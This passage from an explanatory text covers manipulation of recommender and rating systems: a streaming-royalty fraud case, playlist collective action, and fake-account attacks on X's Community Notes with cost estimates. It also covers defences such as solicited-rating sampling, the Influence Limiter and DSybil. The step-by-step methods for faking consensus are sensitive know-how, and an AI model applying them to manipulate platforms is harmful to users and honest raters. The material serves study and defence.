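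Companies suspected him early on. A distributor warned him about one song in March 2018, and a streaming service concluded in 2019 that he had committed fraud. He denied it and demanded proof. The organisation that collects some of the songwriters' royalties stopped paying him in 2023. The plays could be checked against the facts, as the argument for learning from behaviour requires, but this took years.

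Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud on 19 March 2026, and Judge John G. Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months in prison on 6 October, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). The maximum sentence was five years (The Washington Times, 2026). *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (Cooke, 2026) reports that prosecutors had asked for closer to four years. Smith also agreed to return $8 million, less than the indictment alleged he had taken.

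### Stealing royalties without changing recommendations

Smith's scheme worked even if no real person ever heard the songs. A streaming service sets aside a share of its revenue for royalties and divides it in proportion to plays. Suppose $1 million is to be divided among 200 million honest plays. If someone adds two million fake plays, that person collects about $9,900, and everyone else together receives that much less.

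Smith's lawyers argued that he had not really affected any artists or songwriters. Each one probably did lose very little, but the total was in the millions. Music industry groups disputed the argument and told the court that people commit this kind of fraud because they see little legal risk. The groups' members have a direct interest, since they receive more money when services remove false plays.

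None of this shows that the plays changed anyone's recommendations, and the indictment does not allege that they did. The scheme was also badly designed for changing recommendations. To reach real listeners, a song needs links to music that real listeners play, which is why Yang and colleagues chose their target's partners carefully. Accounts that play only Smith's songs would mostly link those songs to each other.

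The two kinds of harm may also call for different checks. *Doing data science with platforms crumbs* (2022) describes an experiment in which Marciel and colleagues used bots to inflate the views of their own YouTube videos. YouTube monetised almost all the false views, although it detected them more accurately on videos that earned no money. It was still unknown whether false views also help a video find a real audience, but there is reason to suspect they can, because recommenders and influential users both tend to favour what is already popular.

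### Fans who each add one song

People can also coordinate their behaviour without bots. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) asked what a group of fans could do for a little-known artist if each of them added one song to one of their own playlists.

The target was a system that suggests songs to continue a playlist. It uses a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, to learn which songs tend to follow which. The fans can't change the model, but they can choose where in each playlist to put the song. One strategy places it directly after the rarest song in the playlist. Nearly half of the songs in the data appeared only once, so the new song may be the only one that follows that rare song anywhere in the data. The other strategy, which suits larger groups, places the song just before a popular song that their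 playlists share, so that many similar examples reinforce each other.

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner trained a public version of a model that the music service Deezer had used for all its customers. The data were a million playlists by American Spotify users. They picked some of the playlists at random to represent the fans, added the song, and counted how often the trained model recommended it for other playlists. Multiplying their reported gains by the size of each group gives these results:

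| Playlists containing the song | Recommended, if placed at random | Recommended, if placed after the rarest song |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (0.02%) | 0% of playlists | 0.46% |
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 0.34% | 1.6% |
| 2,000 (0.2%) | 0.86% | 2.1% |

With 200 fans, the song's share of recommendations was about 23 times its share of the training data. In the best case, a song got 40 times as many recommendations as an average song in the same number of playlists. Always putting the song in the same position, such as first or fifth, had almost no effect. The advantage of careful placement shrank as the number of fans grew, partly because random placement also began to work.

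Fans would need to know which songs are rare, but they can estimate this well from public information. Using play counts collected from Spotify's website in 2024, a group with 1% of the playlists achieved over 85% of the gain it would have had with perfect information, even though the playlists were at least seven years old. A group with 0.1% achieved about half.

The effect on other songs was small. Fewer than 15% of the recommendations that the promoted song gained displaced a song that the listener would have wanted. The losses were spread across songs of all levels of popularity, and no artist lost much more than the others. But recommendations are limited, like the royalty pool, so the song could gain a place only by displacing another. If the fans of a thousand artists did the same, much of the benefit would presumably cancel out.

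These fans were simulated, and all of them followed instructions. They were also a random sample of users, whereas real fans of one band have similar playlists, so a real campaign might reach a narrower audience. If the effect depends on the group's share of playlists, a service with 100 million playlists would need 20,000 fans to match what 200 achieved here.

### Is this misuse?

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner present the method as a way for users to regain some influence over platforms where, in their simulation, 10% of artists received 80% of the recommendations. The fans use their own playlists and do not impersonate anyone. They want other people to hear the song, and they have not promised to order their playlists only by how the music sounds.

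On the other hand, the fans choose the song's position for the effect that position has on the model, and the strangers who then receive the song don't know that anyone arranged it. One streaming service's rules, quoted in the Smith indictment, prohibit "artificially promoting Content", but it is unclear whether that covers fans who don't use bots.

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner call a change to a playlist authentic if it adds, removes or replaces at most one song. This limit keeps the playlist enjoyable for its owner, but a change can count as authentic even if the owner dislikes the song or isn't a real person. One person with 200 fake accounts could make the same changes. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge this danger and also warn that famous artists could use the method to increase their lead.

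It seems wrong to treat the fans as fraudsters, because 200 people supporting a song is evidence that some people like it. If one person runs all 200 accounts, their activity shows only what that person wants. Both groups produce the same data, so the model can't separate them. An operator who wants to allow the fans but stop the person with 200 accounts has to look at who controls the accounts.

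### What a false signal costs

Learning from behaviour makes a recommender safer only if the behaviour is expensive to fake. Smith spent at least $1.3 million on accounts, and by his own count his music had received over four billion plays since 2019. That comes to roughly 0.03 cents per play, although the two figures cover slightly different periods and leave out the cost of the songs and computers. Some of the other signals in the cases so far cost far more:

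| False signal | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| A page visit without an account | Almost nothing |
| A song played by one of Smith's accounts | 0.03 cents |
| A rating from a new Amazon account, if no purchase is required | 12 cents for phone verification |
| A paid review of a $25 product, with a purchase | $19.37 |

The most expensive signal in the table is a rating, because the reviewer has to buy something first. The cheapest two are behaviour.

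Even the abundance of behaviour may not make up for this. For the film with 20 ratings and 2,000 plays, matching the honest ratings with false ones would cost $2.40 at 12 cents each. Matching the plays would cost about 65 cents at Smith's price, although there are a hundred times as many of them. A small attacker would pay more per play, because a subscription costs the same whether the account plays one song or thousands. The fee did little to stop Smith for the same reason, since he paid only per account while the services counted every play.

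The cost also depends on who receives the money, as it did for the Amazon sellers. Part of Smith's subscription fees went into the same royalty pools that paid him.

Attackers weigh the cost of an attack against the gain. Smith put his earnings since 2019 at $12 million, or about 0.3 cents per play. That was about nine times what he spent on accounts. If each play had cost him half a cent, the scheme would have lost money. A record company might still have paid that much per play if it expected a hit.

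Making activity harder to fake also excludes data from some honest users. A site that counts only registered users' visits misses everyone who browses without logging in, and a shop that counts only purchases gets no data from people who received the product as a gift. New and obscure items would lose some of the little data they have, which would make them even easier to promote with fake activity.

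## Community Notes on X

A platform can defend against manipulation by making each rating harder to submit. It can also change how it weighs ratings, so that twenty drawn from both sides count for more than a hundred from one side. X (formerly Twitter) does this in Community Notes, where volunteers write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context. Other volunteers rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", and an algorithm uses those ratings to select which notes the public sees.

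X decides which Community Notes to publish by looking for agreement between people who usually disagree, an approach called bridging. An early version, which Twitter launched in 2021 as Birdwatch, used a majority threshold. Under a simple majority, the larger political camp could publish notes against the smaller one, and anybody could enlarge a camp by opening accounts. Meta, TikTok and Google have systems similar to X's current one.

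By the end of January 2025, volunteers had given 126.9 million ratings to 1.85 million notes, according to *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). X classified only 7.9% of the notes as helpful and showed them. It classified 4.0% as not helpful, and the remaining 88.1% needed more ratings.

### One score for everybody

X counts a "helpful" rating as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. It then fits a matrix-factorisation model to the ratings, much like the one Koren and colleagues described for films:

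$$\hat r_{u,n} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here μ is the average of all ratings, and $i_u$ is how much more generous rater *u* is than average. The factors $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on a common scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive when both are on the same side, so the model predicts higher ratings for notes that suit the rater's views. The note term $i_n$ is how helpful people find the note after the model adjusts for their generosity and viewpoints.

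A film recommender adds up all four parts to predict what one person will like. X needs a single answer for everybody, so it uses only the note's two numbers. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), a note must have a note term of at least 0.40 and a factor between −0.5 and 0.5, and pass several further checks. X refits the model every hour and locks a note's status two weeks after a volunteer writes it.

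The model separates volunteers on the left from those on the right using only their ratings. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, fitted it to the public data and compared the factors with politicians' known allegiances. Factors were negative for 95.0% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress and positive for 94.6% of notes on posts by Democrats. The factors also captured the main political divide in the 12 other countries in the study.

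X uses only one factor, far fewer than film models do. Selvam and colleagues argue that extra factors might capture differences in writing style or sense of humour. A note could then get credit for appealing to both people who like jokes and people who don't, which is little evidence that it is right.

### How the factor absorbs one-sided support

If each rater's factor and usual generosity are held fixed, scoring a note amounts to fitting a straight line through points, one for each rating. A point's horizontal position is the rater's factor, and its height $y_u$ is the rating minus the overall average and the rater's usual generosity. The line's slope is the note's factor, and its height at zero is the note term, which is the predicted $y_u$ for a rater with no leaning either way.

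The line minimises the squared errors plus a penalty on each of the note's two numbers. Using Laprevotte's figures for the recent data, this is roughly

$$\min_{i_n,\,f_n}\; \sum_u \big(y_u - i_n - f_n f_u\big)^2 + 9\,i_n^2 + 1.8\,f_n^2$$

The penalty on the note term is five times as heavy as the penalty on the factor. When the model could fit a set of ratings by changing either the line's slope (the factor) or its height (the note term), changing the slope adds a smaller penalty.

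Suppose 40 volunteers of typical generosity all rate a note helpful. The overall average and the typical rater's term are both about 0.17, so each rating has a height of 1 − 0.17 − 0.17, or 0.66. The result depends on where the volunteers stand:

| The 40 "helpful" ratings come from | Note term | Note factor | Passes both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 raters at −0.5 and 20 at +0.5 | 0.54 | 0 | Yes |
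| 40 raters at +0.5 | 0.27 | 0.67 | No |

In the second case, the model attributes most of the support to the note's appeal to one side. More support of the same kind hardly helps, because even a million raters at +0.5 could not raise the note term above 0.29. Milder supporters, all at +0.2, could raise it to 0.55, but the factor would also reach 0.55, which would break the second limit.

This improves on the systems that Lam and Riedl attacked in 2004, where adding more accounts of the same kind pushed a film further up people's lists.

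The heavy penalty also makes it hard for a note to be published with only a few ratings. When support is balanced, the factor drops out and the note term is the average height of the *k* ratings multiplied by *k*/(*k* + 9). Thirteen unanimous "helpful" ratings from typical volunteers give 0.39, and a fourteenth takes the note past 0.40. The constant that tempered Ana's prediction for *Stalker* worked the same way.

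### Accounts that simulate disagreement

The model learns a rater's viewpoint only from that rater's past ratings, so someone who controls an account can choose which viewpoint the model assigns to it. Selvam and colleagues show that this undermines bridging. A group of accounts first rates existing notes as people with a range of opinions would. The accounts then all rate one chosen note helpful, and the model treats this as agreement across the political divide, a result the researchers call synthetic consensus.

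Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes at xAI, and a fifth had been an intern there. They have an interest in presenting the service as well defended, but they also published a weakness in it. The team ran the tests on a copy of the public data and did not manipulate any live notes.

In the first test, 100 simulated accounts each rated 100 existing notes. The researchers wanted to spread the accounts' factors evenly from −0.5 to +0.5, but the factors ended up between about −0.4 and +0.4.

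The second test estimated how many extra ratings would lift a note's term above 0.40. It covered notes less than two weeks old, whose status X had not yet locked. The table gives the share of notes that fewer than ten added ratings could push over the threshold:

| Notes with a note term below | Added raters between −0.4 and +0.4 | Added raters between −1 and +1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (the "not helpful" mark) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
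| 0.13 (the lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (the median) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (the "helpful" mark) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's headline figure, that up to 10.7% of notes below the median were vulnerable, assumes accounts with more extreme factors than the simulated ones achieved. The fairer estimate for the attack as demonstrated is 7.0%. Volunteers had found nearly all the vulnerable notes mediocre or almost good enough. No note that they had clearly rejected could be promoted with so few ratings.

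The same method works in reverse, and a handful of ratings could take many published notes back below the threshold.

A detector that looks for unusually similar profiles would also have trouble catching these accounts. Like Cheng and Hurley's false profiles, they are designed to differ from one another, and they look like political opponents until they rate the target the same way.

### How a "not helpful" vote can raise a score

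Selvam and colleagues found that, oddly, the fitted line can sometimes make adding a "not helpful" rating the best way to help a note.

Suppose 20 volunteers, all at −0.5, rate a note helpful. Their points sit together at one spot to the left of zero, so they say little about how steep the line should be. The penalties settle the matter with a line that slopes down to the right and crosses zero at 0.24. Then a more extreme volunteer from the same side, at −1, rates the note:

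| The new rating | Slope (note factor) | Height at zero (note term) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.61 | 0.24 |
| Helpful | −0.58 | 0.25 |
| Not helpful | −0.41 | 0.28 |

The "not helpful" point is low and far to the left, so it pulls the left end of the line down. The line pivots around the cluster of 20 points, which raises its height at zero. If people had liked the note because it suited their political side, the most committed member of that side should have liked it most. That person disliked it, so the model attributes the other 20 ratings less to viewpoint and more to the note itself.

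This happens only in the unusual case when the earlier raters are tightly clustered on one side and the new rater is further out on the same side. Selvam and colleagues call the property undesirable. In such a case, an honest volunteer who tries to vote a note down promotes it instead.

Laprevotte points out that a "helpful" vote can also lower a score. A note with 20 ratings from both sides needs an average height of 0.58 for its note term to be exactly 0.40. If a volunteer who likes almost everything, with a rater term of 0.50, then rates it helpful, the height of that rating is only 1 − 0.17 − 0.50 = 0.33, and the note term falls to just under 0.40. It is still strange that a favorable vote lowers the score, but this case is easier to defend because praise from someone who praises everything is weak evidence.

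### What $30.50 buys

Selvam and colleagues estimate that manipulating one note's score would cost $30.50. Volunteers need a phone number from a trusted carrier, which costs about $3 a month on a cheap American plan. A rating takes about ten seconds, or five cents of labour at California's minimum wage. If a note needs ten ratings, then

$$10 \times \$3 + 10 \times \$0.05 = \$30.50$$

That is a little more than the price of one and a half paid Amazon reviews in the earlier example, but the sum leaves out some of the attacker's work. The simulated accounts each rated 100 notes to establish a viewpoint, so ten of them would need 1,000 ratings, which adds $50 at five cents each. Accounts must also be at least six months old. But an attacker could lower the cost per note by automating some of the work or using the same accounts on many notes.

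The estimate also covers only the matrix factorisation, and X surrounds it with other safeguards. Three of them bear on this attack:

| Safeguard | What X does | Likely effect on simulated consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated raters | Looks for groups with suspicious patterns of rating the same notes, and can drop their ratings | Grows each time the attacker reuses the accounts |
| Most active raters | Recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and asks for more ratings if a note then scores too low | Matters only if the accounts become very active |
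| Support from both sides | Requires at least four "helpful" ratings from raters on each side of zero | Small, because the accounts already cover both sides |

The first note may be easy to manipulate, but a long campaign with the same ten accounts would be much harder to hide. This matters more to someone who wants to influence an election than to someone who cares about one post.

The calculation also assumes that nobody else rates the note. In practice, many more volunteers see a note once it is published, and their honest ratings can take it down. The attacker would then have to add more ratings to keep it up. Still, a bad note that stays up for only an afternoon may achieve the attacker's goal, since most posts get most of their attention early.

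Some of the simplifications make the attack look harder than it is. For instance, the researchers added ratings one at a time, choosing the best at each step, and a better-planned combination might need fewer. The real cost for a single note could therefore be above or below $30.50. The estimate is useful for its breakdown, in which accounts make up nearly all of the cost.

### Asking people who did not choose the note

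Community Notes would be harder to manipulate if X required more ratings or stricter identity checks, but requiring more ratings would delay good notes, and stricter checks would turn away honest volunteers. Selvam and colleagues looked for a defence that avoids both problems, and X has deployed the one they found.

The attack depends on attackers being able to choose which notes they rate. X also asks a sample of contributors to rate notes they did not seek out. It now calculates a second score from these requested ratings alone. If a note's two scores differ too much, X does not show it. Everyone can still rate whatever they like, so X loses no ratings.

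Suppose X asks a random 1% of volunteers about each note. An attacker who needs ten accounts in the sample would have to control about 1,000, which would cost $3,000 instead of $30. Sampling multiplies the attacker's cost by one divided by the share of volunteers asked, so asking 10% would multiply it only by ten.

The check has to allow some disagreement because small samples are noisy. If 70% of volunteers would call a note helpful, a random sample of five will include two or fewer supporters about 16% of the time. A strict limit would therefore block many good notes, but loosening it would let some manipulated notes through. This makes the check weakest when few people have answered, as is likely in a note's first hours.

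Solicited ratings are also useful for auditing. Laprevotte used them to grade the notes that X published between November 2025 and August 2026. Of the sampled ratings that were either "helpful" or "not helpful", 91% were "helpful". If coordinated accounts had gotten a large share of these notes published, the sampled volunteers would presumably have rated them lower. But a few dozen manipulated notes would barely change an average over tens of thousands.

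### Good notes that never appear

Keeping a correction off a post is easier for an attacker, since most notes fail to appear anyway. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied this with simulated volunteers in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*. Because nobody knows how helpful a real note is, they invented notes with known helpfulness and viewpoint, generated ratings from the Community Notes model's own assumptions, and ran X's published code on those ratings.

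When each of 2,000 volunteers rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm missed only 1.3% of the notes that deserved publication. When ratings were as sparse as they are on X, it generally missed more than 40%, even though every volunteer was honest. It missed more than 80% when some volunteers rated much more generously than others. When the notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of those it published fell short of the standard for publication.

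These error rates overstate the problem, because a note that should score 0.39 but scores 0.41 counts as a complete failure. In the simulations without polarisation or dishonest raters, published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than the ones that should have appeared. The failure to publish helpful notes is a larger problem than the publication of the wrong ones.

Truong and colleagues then made some of the volunteers dishonest. These volunteers rated poor notes normally but tended to vote down good ones. When about 12% of volunteers did this consistently, the algorithm published no helpful notes. When the dishonest raters attacked only one side's notes, about 20% of volunteers were needed to suppress all the good notes on that side, and the other side's notes were unaffected. When volunteers were polarised and preferred to rate notes from one side or the other, as few as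 5% could suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

False raters can take down a note when they make up about a fifth of its raters, whereas the robust averages described earlier fail only when half of the raters are false. The false raters don't need a majority because they only have to pull the note term below 0.40. A note with 60 ratings from both sides, which is close to the median for published notes, has a note term of 0.57 if every rating is "helpful". If 12 of the 60 are "not helpful", the term falls to exactly 0.40, and one more "not helpful" rating takes the note down.

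X's code filters out raters whose ratings match the final outcome less than two-thirds of the time. In the simulations, this filter worked well against dishonest raters while they were rare. Once there were enough of them to change the outcomes, their ratings matched those outcomes, and the filter stopped removing them.

A group's influence on a note depends on its share of that note's ratings. The simulated raters were spread across all the notes, but a real group could concentrate on a few. It might therefore need fewer than a fifth of X's volunteers, which would be more than 200,000 people and more than any campaign is likely to recruit. A small minority of volunteers also supplies a disproportionate part of all ratings, so a group can reach a given share of ratings with a smaller share of members. These very active volunteers are selective about what they rate and more politically polarised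 than others, according to *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026).

Laprevotte proposes that X also publish a note if its ratings are at least as favourable, on eight measures, as those of at least five notes it has already published. In a test on 857,256 past notes, the rule would have added 35,945 to those X had shown. Sampled volunteers rated the additions slightly less helpful than the notes X had chosen, at 86% against 91%.

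In Laprevotte's tests, the new rule also made notes harder to suppress but easier to promote. A single established account could suppress 24.4% of targeted notes under the existing system but only 5.6% under the new rule. Five accounts could promote 4.0% of targets under the existing system and 17.7% under the new rule. Because the rule lowers the bar for both good and bad notes, an operator has to decide whether it is worse to withhold good notes or to show bad ones.

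### Notes about elections

Some notes fail without any manipulation, because the two sides sincerely disagree about them. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared notes about four elections with all notes from the same weeks:

| Election | Election notes that X showed | All notes that X showed |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
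| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

For notes that reported scams, frauds and impersonation, the figure was 39%. Hardly anyone is in favour of scams, whatever their politics.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that the system, by design, moderates polarising content too little. The figures alone can't show that the missing election notes deserved to appear, and some were probably partisan arguments that X was right to hold back. But the method would also give accurate notes low scores if one side refused to accept them. It measures agreement, which is a poor guide to accuracy on the subjects where people have the strongest reasons to deceive each other.

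An attacker who posts a false claim about an election also benefits from this deadlock without having to create extra accounts.

### Whose ratings should count for more

If X could tell which volunteers judge notes carefully, it could rely on fewer ratings and give manipulators less influence. It first tried to do this in September 2022 with a score called Rating Impact, which rises when a volunteer's ratings match a note's eventual outcome and falls when they don't. New volunteers need a minimum score before they can write notes.

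*Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that volunteers on the minority side moved towards the majority over time. The minority side's share of raters fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and its members' average distance from the centre of the scale fell from 0.52 to 0.41. Controversial topics also received relatively fewer notes. The researchers suspect that volunteers had begun to rate notes the way they expected others to.

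Twitter also changed owners in October 2022, which could have altered who took part and what they argued about. The researchers tried to account for changes in membership by comparing existing volunteers with new ones, and found a larger shift among those who had experienced the change of rules. The evidence is only suggestive, but if they are right, the score reduces the open disagreement that bridging needs.

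Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, propose a weight that does not reward agreement with a side. They add one number per rater to the model:

$$\hat r_{u,n} = \mu + i_u + \rho_u\, i_n + f_u f_n$$

The new number $\rho_u$ measures how strongly a volunteer's ratings follow the quality of notes, after the model has removed that person's generosity and viewpoint. In X's model it is 1 for everybody. Someone who rates at random, or purely by party, would get a value near zero. Leaving out the penalty, the note term becomes

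$$i_n = \frac{\sum_u \rho_u\, d_u}{\sum_u \rho_u^2}$$

where $d_u$ is the part of a rating that generosity and viewpoint don't explain. Suppose three careful raters have a ρ of 1.2 and a *d* of 0.6, and two careless ones have a ρ of 0.2 and a *d* of −0.4. A plain average gives the note 0.20. The weighted version gives it 0.45, because the careless ratings hardly count.

Goyal and colleagues tested this on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 American presidential election. On notes with many ratings, their version needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match the existing model's accuracy. They measured accuracy as closeness to the score a note would eventually get with many more ratings, because there is no independent record of which notes were right.

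Needing fewer ratings would be valuable because notes have much less effect when they appear late. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite research in which posts got about 50% fewer reposts when a note appeared within 12 hours, but less than 10% fewer when it appeared after about 48 hours. In early 2025, half of the notes X published appeared more than 15 hours after the post.

The weights also reduced the damage in simulated attacks, where groups of raters tried to shift the scores of notes from the opposing side. These simulations are a fair test against partisans who vote carelessly, but a weaker one against the accounts that Selvam and colleagues describe, which behave like believable volunteers for their first hundred ratings. Such accounts might earn a high weight before they use it, and their ten ratings would then count for more than they do now.

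New accounts pose a related problem. The model gives a volunteer with few ratings a factor near zero, because those ratings don't provide evidence of a leaning. Goyal and colleagues point out that this makes the newcomer look like a neutral rater, and neutral raters have the most influence on the note term.

Researchers do not yet agree on how to measure volunteers' reliability. Alimohammadi and colleagues would give more weight to volunteers whose ratings stay close to what the model predicts for them, even if they often disagree with the majority. Goyal and colleagues object to equating consistency with quality, because a loyal partisan is very consistent. Both groups would rather not penalize dissent, but they disagree on whether a predictable dissenter's ratings provide any information about the note.

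### Published code and data

X publishes the code that scores the notes and, after a 48-hour delay, nearly everything needed to run it, so anyone can work out where each rater and note stands. Attackers of most other recommenders have to guess this information or practise on a stand-in model. Selvam and colleagues assume that this preparation takes no effort, and they see no way to make it harder without giving up the openness.

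The same openness made all of this research possible. Outsiders could check that the factor follows political divisions, measure how many election notes go missing and test better weights on real ratings. Stanford University and X developed the attack together, and X put a defence in place before publication.

Keeping the scores secret would give some protection, since an attacker who couldn't see them would waste ratings. But Xie and colleagues' false profiles still worked when tuned on a model other than the one they attacked. Accounts would be an attacker's main expense whether or not the code was public. The 48-hour delay is a sensible compromise because it barely hinders auditors, while attackers usually care about posts that are spreading now.

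The sampling check works well with open code because publishing the method doesn't reveal which volunteers X will ask next. It follows Kerckhoffs's principle by relying on a small, constantly changing secret rather than a hidden design.

Meta uses the same core method as X and has reported publishing about 6% of proposed notes. It gives outsiders no access to its data or code, so Truong and colleagues had to test X's algorithm instead, and nobody outside the company can say how many false ratings it would take to publish a note on Facebook.

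## Limiting how much influence an account can have

X's sampling check protects a note without anyone having to identify which volunteers are lying. A recommender can do something similar without limiting how many accounts people open. It can give each new account almost no influence over predictions and increase that influence only as the account's ratings prove useful.

### Reputation as a stake

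Paul Resnick, one of the designers of GroupLens, and Rahul Sami proposed such a system, the Influence Limiter, in 2007. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) summarises it. The idea comes from prediction markets, which reward or punish traders for the changes they make to a shared forecast.

The Influence Limiter takes ratings in the order they arrive and records how far each one moves the prediction for a target user, such as Ana. If Ana later rates the item, the system checks how much more or less accurate the move made the prediction, and raises or lowers the reputation of the account that submitted the rating by that amount. On the next item, the system limits how far the account can move the prediction, so that even its worst possible mistake could not take its reputation below zero.

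In this simplified example, Ana's rating of a film is 1 if she likes it and 0 if she doesn't. The prediction is the probability that she will like it, and the error is the squared difference between the prediction and her rating. A new account starts with a reputation of 0.11 and praises two films. Without a limit, its praise would raise each prediction from 0.5 to 0.9.

| | First film | Second film |
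|---|---|---|
| Reputation before | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Prediction before the account's rating | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Prediction after it, with the limit | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Ana's verdict | Likes it | Dislikes it |
| Change in error | 0.25 → 0.16 | 0.25 → 0.45 |
| Reputation after | 0.20 | 0 |

The limiter stops the first prediction at 0.6 because, if Ana disliked the film, the error would rise from 0.25 to 0.36 and use up the account's entire reputation of 0.11. She likes it, so the account gains 0.09 and can move the prediction for the second film further. It is wrong about that film and loses all 0.20 of its reputation. The account has reduced the error by 0.09 and increased it by 0.20, so its net damage is 0.11, the same as its starting reputation.

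To limit Sybil attacks, the system starts each new account with a reputation of *c*/*n*, which keeps the total damage from *n* fake accounts below *c*. If *c* is 1 and *n* is 100, each account starts with 0.01 and can move its first prediction only from 0.50 to 0.51. Resnick and Sami proved that, under mild assumptions about the attacker's strategy, this limit holds however few raters are honest. A rater who wants as much influence as possible also does best by rating honestly.

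The limit *c* applies to one target user, or to a group who all get the same recommendations, so an attacker can do up to that much damage to each member of a service separately. Resnick and Sami left open how to combine evidence from many users safely.

### What honest raters lose

An honest newcomer starts with the same reputation of 0.01 as a fake account. In the example, a newcomer who is right about every film has to rate seven films before they can move a prediction all the way from 0.5 to 0.9. If the operator prepares for 10,000 fake accounts instead of 100, the newcomer starts with 0.0001 and has to rate 14. Each correct rating roughly doubles a small reputation, so the number of ratings needed grows with the logarithm of *n*/*c*. Resnick and Sami proved that the total information the limiter discards from an honest rater is at most of this order.

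In a second paper in 2008, they showed that no other design can do fundamentally better. Any system with the same protection must, in the worst case, discard information of the order of log(*n*/*c*) from every honest rater. The proof uses attackers who rate at random. If 1,000 fake accounts guess Ana's verdicts by coin toss, about one of them will still have a perfect record after ten films. With a million accounts, about one will still have a perfect record after 20. Until then, the operator can't distinguish a lucky guesser from somebody who understands Ana's taste, so it has to restrict both.

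It follows that no useful recommender can withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts, because it would have to ignore everybody.

### Credit for obvious opinions

The Influence Limiter's bound counts only the immediate effect of a rating. Suppose a new film is certain to be a hit with people like Ana. A program that praises it first will improve the prediction and earn reputation, even though honest raters would have supplied the same information an hour later. The program can then use that reputation to promote a bad film. Ana has lost almost nothing by the limiter's measure, but she would have been better off if the program had never rated anything.

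In *DSybil*, Yu, Shi and colleagues (2009) make this criticism of credit based on voting order. They also reject trial periods, in which a new account has to vote for, say, ten good items before its votes count. A fake account can cast ten correct votes and then start cheating, and those ten votes don't help Ana because the system ignored them.

DSybil is a recommendation algorithm for services such as Digg, a site where readers voted for news stories, and it assumes that a given reader finds each story either good or bad. For each reader, it keeps a separate trust score for every other account, starting at zero. It works as follows, with trust scaled so that a total of 1 is enough support for a story:

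1. DSybil adds up the trust of each story's voters. If any story has a total of at least 1, it recommends one of those stories. Otherwise it picks a story at random.
2. If Ana likes a story that had less than enough support, the voters who had no trust share 0.5 equally among them. DSybil then doubles the trust of all the story's voters.
3. If she likes a story that already had enough support, nobody's trust changes.
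4. If she dislikes a story, its voters lose half their trust.

The third rule prevents fake accounts from earning trust by adding votes to stories that are already popular. If Ana was going to see the story anyway, one more vote for it didn't help her.

Suppose four strangers voted for a random story that Ana likes. Each gets 0.125, which doubles to 0.25, so the next story they all vote for will have enough support. If a million fake accounts had also voted for the first story, each of the four would have ended up with only about a millionth. An honest voter would then need 20 more doublings to reach 1 alone. Multiplying the number of fake accounts by ten thousand, to ten billion, would add 14 doublings, for a total of 34.

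### What DSybil guarantees

The same logarithm appears in DSybil's guarantee. The expected number of bad stories that Ana reads, over her whole time on the service, is at most

$$\frac{1+2p}{p\,f}\; D\,\big\lceil \log_2 4(W+M)\big\rceil$$

Here *M* is the largest number of fake votes on any story, *W* is the largest number of honest votes on any story, and *p* is the smallest share of good stories in any selection Ana chooses from. *D* is the smallest number of readers with Ana's taste who have together voted for a fraction *f* of the good stories. Yu and colleagues proved that no algorithm can improve on the *D* log *M* part by more than a constant factor.

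The guarantee is useful only if *D* is small. In a year of Digg data, with 44.7 million votes on 36,103 stories, fewer than five like-minded readers covered 60% of the stories, even when only one user in a hundred shared Ana's taste. A few people vote so often that a handful of them can guide everyone with similar taste. If everyone had voted equally often, covering 60% of the stories would have taken at least 240 like-minded readers.

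Yu and colleagues then calculated the worst case for a DSybil user who picks 20 stories a day from 100 good and 100 bad ones, with up to ten billion fake votes on each story. At most about 12% of the stories she reads would be bad, compared with 50% if she chose at random. If she had used DSybil for a day before the attack began, this would fall to about 6%, and after a month to about 4%. Without an attack, it was 1.3%.

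These results depend partly on invented data. Digg showed only votes in favour, so the researchers had to make up the bad stories, and they chose the like-minded readers at random. They also assumed that real people can be sorted into groups whose members have nearly the same taste. The method doesn't suit films rated from one to five stars, or services that people visit only a few times.

DSybil can cope with an unlimited number of fake accounts over time, but it needs a limit on how many vote for the same story, so it doesn't contradict Resnick and Sami's result. If a story gets more than about a billion votes, DSybil requires each account to solve a one-minute computing puzzle every week. The researchers estimate that casting ten billion votes would then take a network of a million hijacked computers.

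Fake accounts can also exploit the rule against easy credit. They can earn some trust and then vote for every good story that honest readers support, so that each story already has enough support and the honest readers gain no trust. Yu and colleagues call this choking. Their guarantee accounts for this attack, and they show that giving credit for every good story would be worse, because the possible damage would then grow in proportion to the number of fake accounts.

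### Letting Ana's ratings sort the data

Some algorithms become harder to manipulate as the person receiving recommendations rates more items, even though they don't track any user's reputation. Van Roy and Yan proved this in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, which appeared in a journal in 2010 as *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering*.

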